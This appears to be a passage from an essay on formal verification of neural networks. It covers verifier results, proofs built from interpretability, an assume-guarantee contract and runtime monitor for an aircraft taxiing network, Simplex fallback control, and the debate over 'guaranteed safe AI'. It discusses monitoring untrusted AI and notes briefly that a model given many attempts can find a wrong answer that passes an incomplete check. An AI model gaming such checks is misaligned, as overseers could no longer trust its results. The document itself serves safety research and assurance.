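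2. CoVeNN searches for extreme outputs by trying inputs, and finds values only from −2 to 2 and −4 to 4.
3. It guesses ranges in between, −3 to 3 and −5 to 5, and asks the verifier to prove them.
4. The verifier can't, but its attempt does establish −4 to 4 and −7 to 7, and these are narrow enough.

A bad guess wastes time but can't make the result wrong, because the next block uses only ranges that the verifier has proved.

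The researchers tested CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 properties each. For the networks that classify images, the property was local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same if every pixel of one particular image changes by at most a small amount. The other networks compress an image and rebuild it, and the rebuilt image had to stay close to the original. NeuralSAT, the best verifier working alone, proved 14 of the 140 properties. CoVeNN proved 95 using NeuralSAT, or 45 without the narrowing steps.

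Most of the gain came from saving memory. On five of the seven networks, NeuralSAT alone ran out of time or exhausted the graphics card's 24 gigabytes. On a network small enough to check whole, CoVeNN and NeuralSAT alone each proved 11 of 20 properties. CoVeNN passes only a range for each unit from one block to the next, so if it cut the small network above between its two blocks, it would still conclude "0 to 2". Inside a block, the verifier can track relations between units, which is a reason to cut in as few places as memory allows.

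The largest network had 110 layers and about a million neurons, and CoVeNN proved 13 of its 20 properties. The largest network in the field's annual competition at the time had only 21 layers. But the 110-layer network has only about 706,000 weights, and Mistral 7B has roughly 10,000 times as many. Each proof also covers just one image and its near copies, and doesn't show that the network's answer for that image is right.

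Researchers usually test claims about circuits on sample inputs, but similar proofs can strengthen those claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses network verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the full network over a continuous range of inputs. The verifiers can also prove that a circuit still agrees when values in the rest of the network vary within set limits.

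### Sub-models small enough for a diagram

For a very small network, a program can work out the network's answer to every possible input and store the results as a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the input. The diagram makes it quick to check, for example, whether the answer ever depends on a person's gender, but it is hard to build. In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, Brassart and Simon measured how long building it takes for networks with one layer of ten hidden units, in which every signal is 0 or 1. It took 0.18 seconds with 10 inputs, under two minutes with 20, and 45 minutes with 25.

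They therefore convert only small sub-models, which they train alongside a larger network. The combined answer is "yes" if the network or any sub-model outputs yes. On four small datasets about people, a single sub-model accounted for 75% to 94% of the positive answers. If the diagram shows that the sub-model ignores gender, anyone it accepts would also have been accepted if their gender were different. People the sub-model doesn't accept have no such guarantee, since the larger network decides their cases.

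Brassart and Simon call the covered decisions "formally verified", which readers could easily mistake for "correct". On the census data behind the 94% figure, about 23% of the combined model's positive answers were wrong. The large network can't correct a sub-model's mistaken yes, because the combined model answers yes whenever any sub-model does.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but there are usually far too many inputs to run. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten the proof by using an explanation of how the network works. They trained 151 copies of a one-layer transformer to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all and compare the short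 proofs' results with the true accuracy.

The networks had learned to pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next one down, and to copy the number that got the most attention. Gross and colleagues used such facts to group inputs and check only the worst case in each group:

| Proof | Calculation steps | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% (exact) |
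| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortest proofs had the same problem as the example with x and 1 − x. A quick way to find a lower limit for a sum is to minimise each term separately, but the minima may occur at different values of a shared variable, which makes the limit too low. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the shared variable's average effect out of one term and into the other. In the example, this would combine x and 1 − x into 1 before the minimum is taken. Without this step, the 70.2% guarantee dropped to 34.9%.

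They could not solve a related problem. The explanation only approximately describes the network, and each approximation leaves a small error. These errors mostly cancel out, but the error bound in a proof has to cover the worst possible combination unless somebody can show why it doesn't occur. For one part of the network, simplifying each matrix separately gave a bound orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee useless.

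Later work has produced useful guarantees only for networks that are also very small. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn to combine two reorderings of five objects. Their proofs ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to replace the handwritten explanation with an automatic one, for a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. A second network learns to describe the model's activations as sums of features, which are patterns that researchers can often interpret. The proof works out the effect of each feature separately, so it needs an error term wherever several features act on one neuron. The resulting bound is informative for a single layer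 of a certain type, but for the full model the errors are so large that the proof guarantees nothing. Adding a penalty during training reduced the interactions, raising the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the description.

### Deriving a contract for a camera network

Even a verifier that could handle any network would need a property to prove. Galois, a formal methods company, gives the example of a network that tells stop signs from trees. Its input is a grid of pixel values, and nobody can write down which grids show a stop sign. But when a network is part of a larger machine, engineers can work out which of the network's outputs would be dangerous.

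*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network uses a camera image to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line. A controller then directs the plane to go straight, turn left or turn right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

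The researchers split the system into two parts. One contains the controller and the plane's movements, and the other contains the camera and the network. As in other assume-guarantee proofs, the first part has to be safe whenever some assumption A is true, and the second part has to make A true.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), had proposed such a split but left open how to connect a contract for the network to the safety of the whole system. In 2023 they calculated A automatically, without looking at the network at all:

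1. Check the controller with perfect estimates. It was safe, so any remaining danger had to come from wrong ones.
2. Let the estimates be anything at every step, and find all the ways the plane can leave the taxiway or turn too far.
3. Trace each failure back to the last estimate that could have prevented it, and forbid that estimate in that situation.

The result is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety. Within this model, a network can cause a failure if and only if it violates that assumption.

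The assumption permits many wrong estimates. Suppose the plane is well to the right of the line and pointing further right, so it has to turn left. The network may estimate this correctly, but it may also estimate that the plane is on the line and pointing right, or that it is off to the right and pointing straight ahead. The controller turns the plane left in all three cases, though an ordinary accuracy test would count two of these estimates as errors.

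The assumption is also much smaller than the system. When the researchers divided the network's outputs into 303 possible values, the model of the controller and plane had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. A laptop calculated the assumption in 82 seconds.

Păsăreanu and colleagues did not prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, because they considered such a proof infeasible. It would require a mathematical model of everything the camera might see, including changes in the light. A proof is more realistic for a small network whose inputs are a few sensor readings. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes Vehicle, a language in which an engineer writes the network's specification once. Vehicle translates the specification into a training objective, a query for a network verifier, and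 a statement that a general theorem prover can use in a proof about the rest of the machine.

### When the assumption usually holds

If nobody can prove the assumption, engineers can measure how often it is true. The proof about the other half is still useful, because the plane can be unsafe only if the assumption fails:

chance of an unsafe trip ≤ chance that the assumption fails at some point in the trip

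Suppose the network breaks the assumption on one image in 10,000, and a trip involves 1,000 images. The chance of at least one violation during the trip is then at most 1,000 × 0.0001, or 10%. This bound holds even if the errors aren't independent. But as with the invoice parser, the failure rate applies only to the mix of inputs in the test, so a rate measured on sunny days can't be used for trips in fog.

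Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated their network's errors from 11,108 images. When the plane was near the centre line, the network placed it in the correct distance band, out of three, 96% of the time. When the plane was farther out, where mistakes matter more, this fell to 60% on one side and 32% on the other. As trips got longer, the chance of breaking the assumption approached 100%, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

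So they turned the assumption into a runtime monitor, a small program that checks the network's estimates and aborts the trip as soon as one violates it. In their model, the plane with the monitor never left the taxiway. Because a violation now only interrupts the trip, the violation rate measures how often the system becomes useless rather than dangerous.

The monitor has to work without the plane's true position, which the network is there to estimate. It can do so because, in the model, the starting position and the commands so far determine where the plane is. A real plane can also slip on ice or drift in a crosswind, and the guarantee doesn't cover movements the model leaves out.

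### A simple controller in reserve

An abort is safe only if the system then does something safe. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a general design for providing that fallback. A complicated controller, which nobody has to verify, runs the system in normal operation. When necessary, a monitor switches control to a simple controller that engineers can verify. The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still keep the system safe, so it can't wait for the first sign of damage.

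For example, suppose a neural network drives a vehicle at a steady 5 metres per second, and the simple controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

5² / (2 × 2) = 6.25 metres

If the monitor checks for obstacles every half second, the vehicle can travel another 2.5 metres before the next check. The monitor therefore has to brake whenever an obstacle is within 8.75 metres. The proof uses the speed, the brakes and the timing, and it stays valid if a completely different network replaces the current one.

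This works only if the monitor's measurements are reliable. If the distance to the obstacle comes from the same network, the monitor will also miss any obstacle the network misses. A laser rangefinder would avoid that, but it needs its own assumptions about rain and dirt. The system also needs a safe fallback. A vehicle on the ground can usually stop, and the invoice program can hold a payment, but an aircraft in flight can't safely switch off its engines.

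### Checking the answer instead of the model

For some tasks, an ordinary program can check the answer, so nobody needs to prove anything about the model that produced it. The answer may have to come with a certificate, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to check. For example, a proof in Lean is a certificate for a theorem.

Such a check is most useful if it is cheap compared with finding the answer, and complete, meaning that it covers everything people want from the answer. Many checks are cheap, but fewer are complete:

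| Task | Cheap check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Split 8,633 into two smaller factors | Multiply 89 by 97 | Nothing |
| Sort a list of numbers | Compare neighbours and count each value | Nothing, if only the values matter |
| Plan deliveries for an eight-hour shift | Add up the driving times | Unrealistic driving times, or a much shorter route |
| Prove that a program is correct | Run a proof checker | A specification that doesn't say what people meant |
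| Read the amounts on an invoice | Add the net price and the tax | Amounts copied from another bill |

The difficulty of checking an answer also depends on what the answer is. If a model finds a delivery plan that fits the shift, the plan itself is the certificate. If the model's answer is that no plan fits, the checker needs a proof that rules out every possible plan, and that proof may be enormous.

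A complete check removes many of the earlier difficulties with trained parts. If the mix of inputs changes or the provider replaces the model, the worst result is that the checker rejects more answers. An incomplete check doesn't give this protection, because a model that gets many attempts may eventually find a wrong answer that passes. For a supplier e-mail or a medical diagnosis, there is usually no complete check, and the only evidence that the answer is right is somebody's judgement.

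### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed extending this kind of assurance to AI systems that act in the world, an approach they called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on the yearly chance of a serious accident.

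The taxiing aircraft is a small example of the proposal. Its world model describes how the plane moves, its safety specification sets limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees, and its verifier is a model checker. The proposal is controversial because its supporters want the same kind of guarantee for systems whose actions affect people's bodies, computer networks or whole societies.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson argues that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about the real world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and estimates that the proposals involving biology require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".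 Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the basic laws of physics are known for everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. Another commenter answered that someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict how it freezes under pressure. In practice, scientists connect these levels of description using measurements and approximations suited to particular problems. This seems right to me as a description of engineering, and it weakens Omohundro's reply, because a proof needs a model that someone can calculate with, and knowing that exact laws exist doesn't supply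 one.

Omohundro's other argument is stronger. Engineers can design new systems so that proofs about them are possible, instead of having to verify whatever already exists. Omohundro mainly wants to protect infrastructure from hostile AI, using software that has no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. Even an untrusted AI system could design this software and hardware, as long as it supplied proofs that a trusted program could check with little computation.

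A commenter who favours verified code pointed out that a program can come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, but that proving it will never harm anything else is much harder. For instance, it might send a series of harmless-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database server. The specification would have to describe every way other systems can go wrong, which is hard even when those systems are software that people can copy and examine exactly.

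Max Tegmark, another co-author, suggests avoiding proofs about networks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a program that studied a network trained to add numbers, wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned, and proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. The verified code can then replace the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The approach suits tasks that have a short exact algorithm, but people mostly use networks for tasks with no known algorithm of that kind, such as recognising stop signs.

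Since that debate, the effort of writing proofs has become a much weaker objection. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a person with a PhD by 2026, and AI agents have since written the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and millions of lines of proof about existing software. World models have not improved as quickly. The large software proofs of 2026 rely on models of processors and operating systems. People designed and documented these systems, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich still found a bug in an official processor description. Dickson's objection therefore still applies to biology and to most of what an AI system might do among people, but it has little force against a proof that a program protects its own memory.
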